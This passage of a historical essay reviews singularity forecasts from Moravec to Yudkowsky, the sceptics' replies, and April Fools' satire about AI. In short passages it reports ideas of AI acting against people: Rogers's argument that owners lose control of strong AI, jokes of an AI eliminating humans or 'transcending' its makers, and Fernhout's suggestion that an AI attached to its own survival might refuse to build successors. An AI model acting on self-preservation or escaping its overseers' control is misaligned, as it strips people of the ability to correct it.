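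| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, with a budget like the Apollo programme's | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with an effort like the weapons laboratories' | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

At first, Moravec's predicted date moved back by more than a year for each year that passed, as a sceptic would expect. But his first two estimates assumed crash programmes that no government ever funded. After he dropped that assumption, his date barely moved for about fifteen years, even though his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose tenfold. Computers had become cheaper faster than he expected, which roughly offset the increase.

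Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to do 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech built a machine that fast in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, found that computing cost about three times what Moravec's 1997 graph implied for 2015, a gap of less than two years' progress at the pace he had assumed.

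Virginia Tech's machine had the computing power that Moravec once thought the brain needed, but it was no closer to thinking than any other computer of 2004. In an imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky later granted that Moravec was good at forecasting hardware but called his inference from hardware to a date for AI "completely broken". Moravec based that inference on an observation that has held up better than his retina calculation. Programs for reading print and recognising speech had improved as computers sped up, and the better ones learned from examples, whereas older ones had followed hand-written rules.

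Ray Kurzweil extended the same method in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. The software would come from scanning the brain and copying how it works, which he thought would be possible by about the mid-2020s. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, in 2029. He had bet on that date in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules they fixed in advance.

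Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a second calculation. He estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to his figure for ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times the intelligence of all humanity each year. The arithmetic is sound if the trend lasts forty years and if calculations per second measure intelligence. But it gives no reason to treat 2045 as the turning point, because a ratio of a million or a trillion would have served equally well and given a different year.

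### Bostrom's case for the first third of the century

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) was more explicit about his uncertainty and gave a range for the computing power a humanlike machine would need. His lower limit was Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second. His upper limit was about 10¹⁷, which he calculated by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal.

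The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Computing power would have to double about six times to reach Bostrom's lower estimate and sixteen times to reach his upper one. He assumed that each doubling took 12 or 18 months, so the hardware would arrive between 2004 and 2008 on the lower estimate and between 2015 and 2024 on the upper. AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten more years for such machines.

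The two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, but this shifts the predicted date by only ten doublings, or 10 to 15 years. Forecasts based on computing power therefore seemed robust to even large errors about the brain. Uncertainty about software is a bigger problem for these forecasts, because no known trend can be used to translate it into years.

Bostrom called his date for the software a "wild guess". He thought neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's learning rules by 2012 for programmers to imitate them. He doubted that backpropagation, which trains a neural network by tracing its errors back through its connections, would scale beyond a few thousand neurons. Today's leading AI systems all learn by backpropagation, in networks with many billions of connections. Bostrom was right to expect progress from large networks that learn, but that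 progress came from backpropagation and owed little to new discoveries about the brain.

He also had an answer for people who had heard such predictions before. He argued that computers in the 1970s and 1980s had about as much power as an insect's brain and showed roughly the intelligence of an insect. In his view, the earlier predictions had failed because computers lacked power, and they would soon have enough. This is a better reply than an appeal to patience because it explains the earlier failures and implies that later predictions should do better.

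IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower estimate in 2005, and Bostrom noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have followed. By 2015, when he expected laboratories to have such computing power, neural networks were improving quickly. His explanation that early AI failed for lack of computing power looks largely right, although adequate hardware plainly wasn't enough on its own.

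### The Singularity Institute's deadline

Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence, whereas Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom were trying to predict when it would come. At 20, he posted *The Plan to Singularity* to three mailing lists on New Year's Day 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He set a target of 2010, "with 2005 being preferable", and said that the target was not the most likely date.

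Yudkowsky chose the target because he feared nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He estimated that if progress continued at the same rate and nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 and AI in 2020. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that could kill everyone. He therefore thought AI had to arrive at least ten years earlier than it otherwise would. He thought this was possible because programming is easier to speed up than brain surgery or biology.

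Yudkowsky's deadline depended on a forecast about nanotechnology that was badly wrong. The weapons he feared still do not exist. Missing the deadline doesn't show that he misjudged how fast AI was advancing, but his separate estimate for AI, 2020, was also too early, by a much smaller margin.

The plan also responded to the argument that AI's past failures counted against new attempts. Yudkowsky maintained that only one program in the history of AI, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, had been an attempt at a whole mind. Eurisko had invented useful strategies for games and designs for computer chips. "There is no long history of failure to contend with," he concluded. Earlier disappointments are weak evidence about the next attempt if nobody has really tried before. But Simon and Newell also thought they were working on the whole mind, and almost anyone with a new design can claim that earlier efforts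 didn't count.

Yudkowsky recalled that a few years earlier he would have predicted a singularity between 2005 and 2020. His real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, but he had widened the range until the singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it. Widening the range was sensible, because people usually make such ranges too narrow, but the singularity still hadn't happened by 2020. He later refused to "project" a date and spoke only of a target, saying he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the singularity in 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year.

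Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel set up SIAI to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", meaning one that would reliably act for humanity's good. The original plan called for an open-source project and a new AI industry. Within months Yudkowsky marked much of it obsolete, because he now thought a small private team could write a "seed AI", a program simple enough for people to build that could then improve itself. In 2001 SIAI's best guess was that its own AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It also started developing a programming language for this AI, Flare, but cancelled it in 2003.

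Four years into the project, Emerson (2004) announced in SIAI's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, that the institute aimed to produce the world's first AGI and that the design framework was "close to completion". The team so far had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. SIAI was seeking donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts to pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary", and one supporter had pledged $2,000. Over March and April, the institute had received donations of $7,000, $1,200, $200 and $200, plus a total of $280 a month from five regular donors.

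The bulletin was more cautious than its most quoted phrase suggests. It gave no date for the singularity and said that "a great deal of work" remained on the theory of Friendliness. SIAI had also adopted a policy of not starting any project that could endanger humanity until someone had proved that the result would be good. That policy was responsible, but it meant that nobody would test the design soon, so outsiders could not tell whether the framework was nearly finished or would never work.

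Yudkowsky has since disowned his early writing. On his website, he told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". This disclaimer covers the plan and the 2001 guess but not the 2004 bulletin, which Emerson, not Yudkowsky, signed.

In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) uses the old predictions to warn readers against relying on Yudkowsky's judgement about the danger from AI. He lists several that he considers wrong or overconfident, including the nanotechnology forecast and the hope of building AGI before 2010. Critics replied that it was unfair to judge Yudkowsky by essays he had labelled as mistaken, some of them written when he was barely an adult. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had selected poor predictions and that a complete list would look better. His examples can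 therefore show that Yudkowsky was once confident and wrong, but not how often this happened.

### Mentifex, Novamente and the SL4 list

Arthur Murray, who posted as "Mentifex", believed that the singularity had already happened. On 19 July 2002, he told the Extropians in *Announcing AI Singularity* (Mentifex, 2002), "We are within the epoch of the AI Singularity now." His program ran in a web browser and had a built-in vocabulary of 36 different words, arranged in one 37-word sentence. The night before the announcement, he had added the ability to handle negative statements such as "robots do not make people", but the user first had to introduce the verb "make" in a positive sentence.

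Murray was sincere. Unlike any of the better-known forecasters, he could let readers check his claim the same day by opening a web page. His announcement shows that a speaker's confidence is weak evidence, because he was far surer of himself than Vinge or Bostrom and had the least to support his claim.

Ben Goertzel's company Novamente had a much more substantial program and hoped to reach human-level AI around the mid-2010s. In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". SIAI made him its director of research in 2007. In 2008 it gave a grant to launch OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Novamente donated the software and designs it had produced since 2001. Eleven interns worked on OpenCog that summer. SIAI then lost interest, and Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010.

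Like Moravec's first estimates, Goertzel's date assumed an effort that nobody funded, so missing the date is weak evidence against his design. But a forecast with this kind of condition can never be proved wrong, because some larger sum might always have been enough. It is fairer to judge Novamente by what its code could do after a small team had worked on it for ten years, and it was nowhere near human level.

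People on SL4 also argued about dates, but an April 2004 thread called "AI timeframes" turned to whether anyone could control a successful AI. In *Re: AI timeframes*, J. Andrew Rogers (2004) argued that the owner would "lose control sooner than later" whether they worked quickly or slowly. He reasoned that an AI earns its owner money only if the owner uses it, and that a stronger AI earns more. Using it attracts competitors, and a competitor with more money can build a stronger one. According to Rogers, an owner who races ahead soon has a machine too capable to control, while one who works slowly and in secret is overtaken by someone less careful.

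Rogers assumed that AI would be cheap to build and easy to steal, but only a few companies can afford the data centres that train the strongest models of the 2020s. Those companies do race one another in much the way he described. His argument doesn't depend on whether the dates forecast in the thread were right.

### The sceptics

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to Kurzweil's book in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008). He agreed that superintelligent machines might exist in a hundred years, but he thought this was less likely than "the nerd community" supposed and did not justify neglecting war, poverty, disease or the climate.

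One of Aaronson's arguments challenged Vinge's belief that a superintelligence would be beyond human understanding, as people are beyond the understanding of animals. He drew on a result from the theory of computation. Very simple machines differ in what they can compute, but above a certain threshold all general-purpose computers can imitate one another and differ only in speed and memory. If minds are like this, and humans are above the threshold, then a person could in principle follow a superintelligence's reasoning by working through it very slowly. This argues against the claim that such a mind would be unknowable in principle, but in practice a person who needed a thousand years to follow one plan wouldn't understand it in any useful sense.

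Aaronson also doubted that the singularity would come by 2045, or even by 2300, because he did not see everything accelerating. Progress in transport and energy had slowed, and people were still dying of preventable causes. This was a fair criticism of Kurzweil, who drew curves for technology in general, but it was a weaker reason to expect slow progress in AI, because computers can keep improving even if aircraft stop getting faster.

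In 2022 Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI, and he has written about his surprise at how quickly language models improved. He was right in 2008 that the singularity was not about to happen, but his estimate that it was centuries away now looks much less plausible than Kurzweil's.

The science journalist John Horgan was harsher. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he cited Yudkowsky's beliefs and a leading geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus as examples of smart people believing things he finds "preposterous". He had given his reasons in 2008 in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that nobody could copy a mind into a machine without knowing the neural code, the rules by which electrical signals in the brain become perceptions, memories and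 decisions. Neuroscientists did not know the code, and he saw no sign that anyone would find it soon.

Horgan was right about neuroscience. The neural code remains largely unknown, and Bostrom's guess of 2012 and Kurzweil's of the mid-2020s for when we would learn how the brain works were both too optimistic. But Horgan, like the people he criticised, assumed that builders of intelligent machines would have to understand the brain first. Engineers trained large language models without that understanding, so his objection failed as a forecast.

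### What happened when the dates passed

Superintelligence had not yet arrived, so the early forecasters had to decide whether to revise their predictions. Vinge kept his range of dates, which was easy because it had not ended. Moravec published a list of his revisions and explained each one.

In 1998 Bostrom outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. In a postscript of March 2008, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, that one could also make a case against, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. The 1998 wording allows this reading, but few readers of the paper would have guessed that he thought the conclusion more likely false than true. Kevin Kelly's later table of singularity predictions mistakenly listed Bostrom's prediction as 2004, which was only his earliest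 date for the necessary hardware.

In *Futurist Thought and Singularity*, a web page from 2010, one enthusiast recalled guessing around 1998 that the technology would be ready between late 2010 and late 2014. He had noticed that other people "push their earlier predictions for singularity further to the future" as time goes on, and he resolved to stick to his own. On Christmas Day 2010, as the period began, he defended his guess by pointing to better programming tools and free machine-learning software.

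In May 2020 he added a note: "Obviously, the singularity had not happened yet." He thought the missing pieces were programs that could write programs and programs that could learn how to learn. In December 2022 he added that both abilities had improved dramatically with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released a few weeks after his previous note, and that the singularity might now be "really, really close".

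The forecaster's renewed prediction is better supported than his original one, although the two sound the same and a sceptic will see only a failed forecast repeated. In 2020 he admitted that the original had been wrong and named what was missing, and by 2022 AI systems had made large advances on exactly those points. When there is progress on obstacles that a forecaster identified in advance, a renewed prediction has evidence behind it that the original lacked.

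SIAI stopped giving dates for its own project and began to speak of much longer periods. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, by SIAI researchers Salamon and Muehlhauser, opened with the claim that humans may create human-level AI "in this century". (Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the institute from 2011 to 2015, later reviewed the AI predictions of the 1950s and 1960s.) The draft also cited psychological research showing that nearly everyone, experts included, is overconfident when estimating probabilities. A span of ninety years is more honest than a guess of 2008 if the forecaster is really that uncertain, but it is also nearly impossible for anyone alive at the time to prove wrong.

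### The comparison with a failed prophecy

People often compared the singularity to a religious apocalypse, as Vinge acknowledged in 2010. He answered that religious analogies exist "in all directions", because technology had begun to touch on the deepest questions about minds. A world full of tiny networked computers, for instance, would resemble the world of animism, in which spirits inhabit ordinary objects. His answer doesn't address the more damaging version of the comparison, which is about how believers behave when the predicted date passes and nothing happens.

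That version usually relies on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman from the Chicago area who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. When neither the flood nor the saucers came, the book reports, the most committed members decided that their faith had saved the world and set out to win converts with new energy. *When Prophecy Fails* attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In this account, the members could not deny that the prediction had failed, so they relieved the discomfort by persuading other people that they had been right.

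Festinger and his colleagues expected this only under five conditions. The believers must hold the belief deeply, have acted on it in a way that is hard to undo, and have one another's support. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it, and events must then undeniably do so. SIAI's founders held their belief deeply and supported one another, and Yudkowsky had staked his career on the project. But they gave target dates and ranges rather than a single day on which the belief would plainly fail. When 2005 ended, a reader of *The Plan to Singularity* could reasonably say that the preferred deadline had passed and that the most likely date was still to come.

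The study, the most famous example of believers doubling down after a failed prophecy, is now in serious doubt. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened papers from Festinger's archive to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. According to Kelly, Martin's group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due. Afterwards its members soon gave up their beliefs, the group broke up, and Martin recanted. He also says the researchers interfered with the group. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and the team fabricated psychic messages.

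Some groups have clung to failed predictions, but it can no longer be assumed that groups normally do, so each case needs its own evidence. The Timelines chronology allows a rough test for SIAI. If Festinger's theory applied, the institute should have recruited harder once its hoped-for years had passed, the most likely of which it had once thought were 2008 or 2010. But most of its growth in publicity came earlier. It planned a campaign around the film *I, Robot* in 2004 and held its first Singularity Summit in 2006. After 2010 it did the opposite of what the theory predicts. It sold the Summit in 2012, and in 2013 it dropped "Singularity" from its name and announced that it would do less outreach and more mathematical research.

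New leaders and donors explain part of that change, and one small organisation is too little evidence to show how believers in general behave. The institute kept its central belief that superintelligence was coming and would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe, but it gave up its predicted dates and the expectation that its own small team would build a superintelligence.

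## April Fools' jokes and satire about the singularity

An April Fools' joke about the singularity supposedly dates from 2004, but no copy has surfaced to show who wrote it, where it appeared or what it said. The Museum of Hoaxes' list of 31 pranks for that day, *April Fool's Day, 2004*, does not include it, but most of the list comes from newspapers and companies, so it could easily have missed a message on a mailing list.

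The list includes a joke about a machine taking over from a person. BMW Canada advertised a car that scanned the driver's eyes and took full control when the driver fell asleep. The slogan was "Lose consciousness, not control." Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and some passengers presumably fall asleep in them. Laughter at an idea in 2004 is therefore weak evidence that the idea was impossible.

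Jokes about the singularity are mainly evidence about the people who tell and understand them. A parody works only on readers who recognise what it exaggerates, so it shows which claims had become familiar, and to whom. A parody written by insiders also shows what they found absurd or embarrassing about themselves.

### The Church of Extropy

The Extropians were joking about the comparison with religion years before Vinge answered it. In late March 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate group killed themselves near San Diego, expecting a spacecraft behind a comet to collect them. On 1 April, Schrader (1997) posted *Heaven's Gate / extropian link found* to the Extropians list, claiming that his morning paper had mentioned them. According to the post, one of the dead had owned a copy of "The Extropian", the paper had called its publishers a "Santa Monica based internet cult", and a cult expert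 had described the singularity as an example of the "Impending Doom" technique.

The date suggests that Schrader invented all this, though he may not have. Lee Daniel Crocker, another member, replied by asking a friend to check his hot tub for hidden cameras, because investigators might discover that Crocker wore boxers. The story also included the sharper criticism that Extropian literature "names no date for the event". This was a fair complaint about many singularity predictions, since a prediction without a date can never be proven wrong.

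Some members did want a church. In August 2001 Brent Allsop, who called himself a cultural Mormon, wrote that he would "give anything" for an Extropian bishop. He also wanted weekly Sunday meetings and a Sunday school for his children, because the Extropians held conferences only every two years. Grigg (2001), in *UU/Trans Church here we come!*, quoted his wish with evident interest. By March 2002 the list had a thread called "Church of Extropia", in which Mike Lorrey asked whether it was a con "when the mark WANTS to be conned".

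Three weeks later, on 1 April 2002, the list received an announcement of the First American Church of Extropy. It carried the name of Max More, the president of the Extropy Institute. The message, *EXTROPY* (More, 2002), began with a real dispute in France, where Rémy Martinot was trying to keep his parents' bodies frozen. Many Extropians planned to be frozen too, hoping future technology could revive them. Members of a church could refuse an autopsy on religious grounds and demand immediate freezing. They could also protest against schoolbooks that ridiculed their beliefs, and challenge laws that interfered with polyamory or brain-enhancing drugs.

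A "Priestess Matasha" would conduct weddings for a reasonable fee, and the church would lobby Congress to make Isaac Newton's birthday a national holiday. (Newton was born on 25 December by the English calendar of his time, so Americans already had the day off.)

Michael Butler told readers that evening to check the date on the emails. He also quoted a "Deacon Russell", who wanted all Fools "segregated from the flock". Randy Smith called the church "a good idea" and said he should join, and he may have been serious. More may not have written the prank. Two days later Butler (2002), in *More wasted bandwidth, move along, nothing to see here*, quoted Crocker referring to "my joke", which suggests that Crocker wrote it in More's name.

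In this prank, the Extropians satirized their own reputation. The author accepted the charge that Extropianism was a religion and then asked what legal benefits came with it. Much of the reasoning was practical. California, for example, does let people object to an autopsy on religious grounds. The prank shows that by 2002 the Extropians knew how they looked to outsiders and could laugh about it. It does not refute the charge, because members of established religions also joke about themselves.

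### Jokes about AI that goes wrong or never arrives

In a 2001 thread titled "Singurapture", John Marlow imagined a press conference given by HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has found a way to end AIDS in Africa, the conflicts in the Middle East and all disease. Its solution appears on a big screen: "ELIMINATE CARBON-BASED BIPEDS." Yudkowsky replied, "Why, look, it's a subgoal stomping on a supergoal." HAL had pursued the subgoal of ending disease at the expense of the supergoal it was meant to serve, which was helping people. Yudkowsky treated a familiar joke about murderous computers as an example of a design error that a programmer might really make.

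Yudkowsky (2003) developed this kind of humour in *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table*, a long list that he posted to SL4 that October. He wrote it as a supplement to GURPS, a role-playing game that uses dice to determine what happens to the characters. Players who badly fail at building a Friendly AI roll three ten-sided dice and look up the total to find out what happens to the world. The table has 27 outcomes and a final entry that requires two more rolls.

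The most likely totals are 16 and 17, at 7.5% each. On a 16, the AI explodes and injures everyone within 30 metres. On a 17, it announces that its microscopic machines will permeate the Earth in seven minutes, but after seven minutes "absolutely nothing happens". Yudkowsky may not have meant to make a film cliché and an anticlimax the most likely disasters.

Many of the other entries start from a plausible idea of what a good AI would do:

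- On a 3, the AI grants every spoken request literally, including those that nobody meant as requests.
- On a 7, it treats each person exactly as that person expects, which is bad news for anyone who expects the worst.
- On an 18, it faithfully carries out anything that a majority of the United Nations General Assembly approves.
- On a 27, people who want a wish granted must mail three forms and a $25 fee to Minnesota and wait through a 30-day review.

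The United Nations entry is the most instructive because a casual reader might count it as a success, especially as the AI respects the spirit of each request. Yudkowsky did not explain why it was a failure, but a majority of governments could vote for something terrible, and nobody could then stop the AI from doing it.

In entry 22, the darkest, the programmers succeed in building their AI, but what they thought was simple negative feedback was unbearable suffering for the machine. It also imagined people in such detail that they were real, and each died when it stopped imagining them. The entry includes the line "Aside from that, everything worked fine." Philosophers and AI researchers now seriously study whether AI systems could suffer.

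In the table, Yudkowsky satirized the hope, which he had once shared, that good intentions and clever programming would be enough. Seven months later Emerson announced in SIAI's bulletin that the institute's design framework was almost finished, so the institute was optimistic even as it joked about catastrophe. Yudkowsky assumed an immensely powerful AI in almost every entry, so the table is no evidence about whether or when such a machine would come.

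The Extropians also joked about the absence of AI. In April 2002 a member known as Spike speculated that a new superintelligence might simulate humanity as it had been at the moment of the singularity. The simulated researchers would have everything they needed to build an AI, yet no AI would emerge. They might conclude that the singularity had just happened and look for evidence. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, replied that it had happened ten thousand years ago in a secret chamber under the Great Pyramid. Ever since, the simulation had been distracting the best minds, including Newton, whenever they got too close to the truth. Yudkowsky added, "Suure AI has stagnated for fifty years. Suuuure."

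They were mocking a belief that no evidence could refute, since a world without AI would count as proof that AI had already arrived. Yet that July, Mentifex told the same list in earnest that the singularity had begun.

### Satire for a wider audience

By 2004 people outside these mailing lists were also writing singularity jokes. On 12 August that year the technology humour site BBspot published Mowbray's mock news story *Computer Intelligence Will Surpass Human Intelligence This Year*. An invented scientist, Paul Radcliff, says the singularity is ahead of schedule because computers are getting smarter and people dumber. In the story, teenagers can no longer pass the Turing test, and even Stephen Hawking is "a lunkhead". Hawking had just admitted to an error about black holes.

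Radcliff expects the superhuman computers to perform feats such as programming a video recorder or understanding the butterfly ballot, the confusing ballot from Florida's 2000 presidential election. In the satire, students at a computer camp have already built a machine with an IQ of 175. It spoke only in Zen koans and Socratic riddles until somebody "accidentally" spilled a hemlock-based solvent on it.

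Mowbray mainly mocked predictions made by extending a curve. Anyone can calculate when two converging lines will cross, even if the only evidence for one of them is a complaint about teenagers. He also identified a real weakness in the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil. Radcliff praises Moore's Law for predicting hardware and says that advances in AI algorithms have been easy to predict too, because "they're essentially nonexistent". Vinge had raised much the same problem a year earlier, when he worried that nobody would learn to organise the hardware into a mind. The joke was a reasonable criticism in 2004, but it went out of date in the 2010s, when methods for training neural networks improved rapidly.

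The story also suggests that even readers of a technology humour site may not have known the term "Singularity". Mowbray mentioned Moore's Law and the Turing test without explaining them, but he told readers that people in "cognitive science circles" called the coming event the Singularity.

Seven weeks later, a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), opened with a mock dictionary entry. It defined the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview" with gravity so strong that no light can be shed on what lies beyond. The entry turns Vinge's event horizon, his image for a future that nobody can foresee, into a description of muddled thinking. One reader summarised a talk in which the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling made a more substantial objection, that singularity theorists assumed a great many people and institutions would simply let it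 happen. Lawmakers, companies and voters might slow it down or stop it. The reader added that nobody had clearly defined the singularity.

On 1 April 2005, the website of *Locus*, science fiction's trade magazine, published a spoof report that the British novelist Charles Stross had become posthuman at 1:07 pm the previous day. *Charles Stross Attains Posthuman Status* (du Flippi, 2005) attributed the change to his purchase of a Sony PSP, a handheld games console. In the story, the change enclosed several cubic miles around the shop in a sphere of frozen time, a device from Vinge's novels. Stross left behind a widow and about ten thousand partial copies of his personality, scattered across the internet.

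The author, writing under a pseudonym, knew this world well. In the story, the novelist Cory Doctorow says he can hardly wait for his own "personal nerd apocalypse". Broderick, who had joked about the Great Pyramid three years before, reports that a visit to another transformed writer has left his internal organs reversed. The humour affectionately mocks people so excited by each new gadget that they see a games console as a step towards godhood. It does not address whether machines can think.

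Brockerhoff (2005), in *april fools*, complained that April Fools' jokes had become stale but thought this one very good "for a science fiction fan". The qualification is fair, since the article would have baffled readers who had never heard of Stross or the singularity.

### Google's CADIE

For April Fools' Day 2009, Google published a joke about the singularity on its website. One second before midnight on 31 March, it announced that a small research group had switched on CADIE, the Cognitive Autoheuristic Distributed-Intelligence Entity. Silicon UK's *Google Springs AI April Fool* describes how CADIE soon had a homepage, a video channel and a blog. In a post called "Independence", the fictional AI lost patience with its makers and wrote, "I have transcended you, Dr. Norvig. Peter."

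Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and in 2023 he co-wrote the essay arguing that AGI already existed. The 2009 joke shows that Google thought its ordinary users would recognise the story of a machine that becomes conscious and surpasses its makers, but it is not evidence that he or Google were already expecting AGI.

Google was a different kind of insider from the Extropians because it had money and real AI research. It was also making fun of rumours about itself. When it began scanning millions of books, some commentators suspected that the real purpose was for an AI to read them. Companies now train language models on huge amounts of text, including books, so the suspicion was sensible even if it was wrong about Google's motive at the time.

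On the morning of 1 April, Fernhout (2009) posted *The Singularity is here* to a mailing list that grew out of Google's hoax of the previous year, a planned Mars colony called Virgle. He identified CADIE as a joke in his first line and then discussed it seriously. Google's mock technical page had described CADIE as "just another Google employee" with one day a week for its own projects. Fernhout thought real machines of this kind were "a decade or two away". He considered the hardware good enough and expected software and content to cause the delay.

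His forecast covers the years from 2019 to 2029, and AI agents now take on work that companies used to give to employees. He also asked what would happen to people's incomes, and quoted *The Triple Revolution*, an old warning that an economy which pays people through their jobs will fail them when machines do the work.

Fernhout also raised a serious objection to the intelligence explosion. He suggested that machines may eventually become too clever, or too attached to their own survival, to help build their successors. A machine that designs a better one risks being replaced by it, just as people do. If it could not ensure that the new machine shared its aims, it would have a reason to stop. He acknowledged that an AI might avoid this risk by upgrading itself gradually without losing its identity.

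Nathan Cravens replied that people picture a single dominant machine mind because they are used to a single president or chief executive, and that a team of different minds might work better. By the next day, Google had replaced CADIE's page with an apology for "disruption(s)" to its service. Fernhout, who had stopped reading in the afternoon, regretted missing the end of the story. He wrote that he had failed to consider that an exponentially improving AI would write more interesting posts as the day went on.

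### A parody of the sceptics

All these jokes mocked people who believed in the singularity, or at least played with the idea. "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", a spoof academic paper from 2017, instead mocked people who said it could never happen. The insiders who wrote it included Ben Garfinkel, who later collected Yudkowsky's failed predictions, and Miles Brundage, who worked with Gary Marcus on a test for AGI.

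The paper claims to refute the idea that machines could ever become larger than humans. Its seven arguments are each modelled on an argument against machine intelligence. One is that scientists have no complete theory of how the human body grows to its full size, because it contains tens of thousands of different proteins, and that nobody can build a machine larger than a human without understanding human largeness. Another is that physical size differs from a deeper kind of largeness, the kind people mean when they call someone "larger than life", and that no machine can truly have this property because science may never explain it.

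Substituting one term for another is a standard way to test an argument. If replacing "intelligence" with "size" turns the reasoning into nonsense, the original conclusion needs more support than that reasoning alone. The argument from proteins closely resembles Horgan's claim about the neural code. Engineers, however, built cranes larger than people without understanding how people grow.

A sceptic could reply that anyone with a tape measure can check whether a crane is larger than a person, whereas researchers still argue about how to measure general intelligence. Replacing "intelligence" with "size" may also remove what made the original argument plausible. The parody therefore works best against claims that superhuman machines are impossible in principle. It does not weaken Aaronson's 2008 objection that they were probably a long way off. It also doesn't support believers' predictions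 of when such machines will arrive, because it addresses only whether they are possible.

### Announcements that readers could not place

Google made two announcements on 1 April 2004, and many readers could not tell which was the joke. It introduced Gmail, a free email service with a gigabyte of storage, when its main competitors offered only a few megabytes. It also advertised jobs at a research centre on the Moon, which was to have 35 engineers, 27,000 servers, two massage therapists and a sushi chef when it opened in spring 2007.

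In the MetaFilter thread *The Googlunaplex* (2004), one reader suggested that the Moon jobs were a decoy to make people believe in Gmail, which was the real hoax. Another suggested the reverse, since a lunar base would be a good way to spend the money from Google's upcoming share sale. "Driving me nuts," a third wrote the next morning, "GMAIL real or not?" An hour later somebody posted a statement by Jonathan Rosenberg, a Google vice president, that Gmail "is not a hoax". He said the company had been having fun with the announcement but was "very serious about Gmail".

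Digital Hit's *General Evans Above Archive for Apr 01, 2004* (2004) preserves posts by a blogger who wrongly concluded that the story was probably a hoax. He noted that *The New York Times* and others had reported it, but he doubted it because of the date, the tone of the press release and Google's history of pranks. He also alerted another news site, which began to doubt the story too, before he corrected himself the same day.

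His evidence was sound, but all of it concerned the source. He could have used the price of hard disks to estimate whether a company with Google's computers could afford to give each user a gigabyte, but he did not. People who reject a claim about AI only because companies often exaggerate are also judging the source without checking the claim. Google was partly to blame too. In *1st April 2004*, the software developer Willison (2004) wrote that a real service with a joke press release "was bound to backfire". The next day, in *2nd April 2004*, Willison (2004) linked to a genuine screenshot, which showed that the service was real more convincingly than any argument about Google's character could.

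The opposite mistake, believing a joke, can last much longer. In *Google April Fools for 2018 and reflections on AI*, Fernhout (2018) recalled that people had kept signing up for the Virgle list over the years because they had found the old Mars announcement and believed it. Fernhout had just believed a week-old joke about a computer game until his child pointed out the date.

By 2023 AI had made such jokes harder to recognise. A mock press release about Vicuna, a real language model that researchers had just put online, circulated among Linux users in Boston. According to the release, Vicuna passed the Turing test and could also administer it, "even to itself", and had passed the entrance exam for Mensa, the high-IQ society, and a game called "Guess What Number I'm Thinking Of". On 2 April, Keville (2023) wrote in *Fwd : AI crosses the AGI threshold* that this was probably an extremely well-planned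 joke, but that "the demo works so well, it is hard to tell". He planned to download the code and build the model himself.

Unlike the Gmail blogger, Keville looked at the product. The same check would have discredited Mentifex's program within minutes, but Vicuna could hold a conversation. It was not an AGI, but claiming that it was one was no longer obviously absurd. The evidence of progress here is the working demonstration, since the joke shows only how one reader reacted to it.

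In the most serious of these cases, Yudkowsky published a post on 1 April 2022 announcing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly SIAI) had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He deliberately left it unclear whether the post was a joke. He wrote that humanity would not learn how to make superintelligence safe in time and would therefore die, and that people should stop expecting to survive and try to fail with more dignity.

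He proposed a unit for dignity, based on the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds earns one bit, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely may see no point in a project that adds one percentage point, and the scale is meant to give that person a reason to continue.

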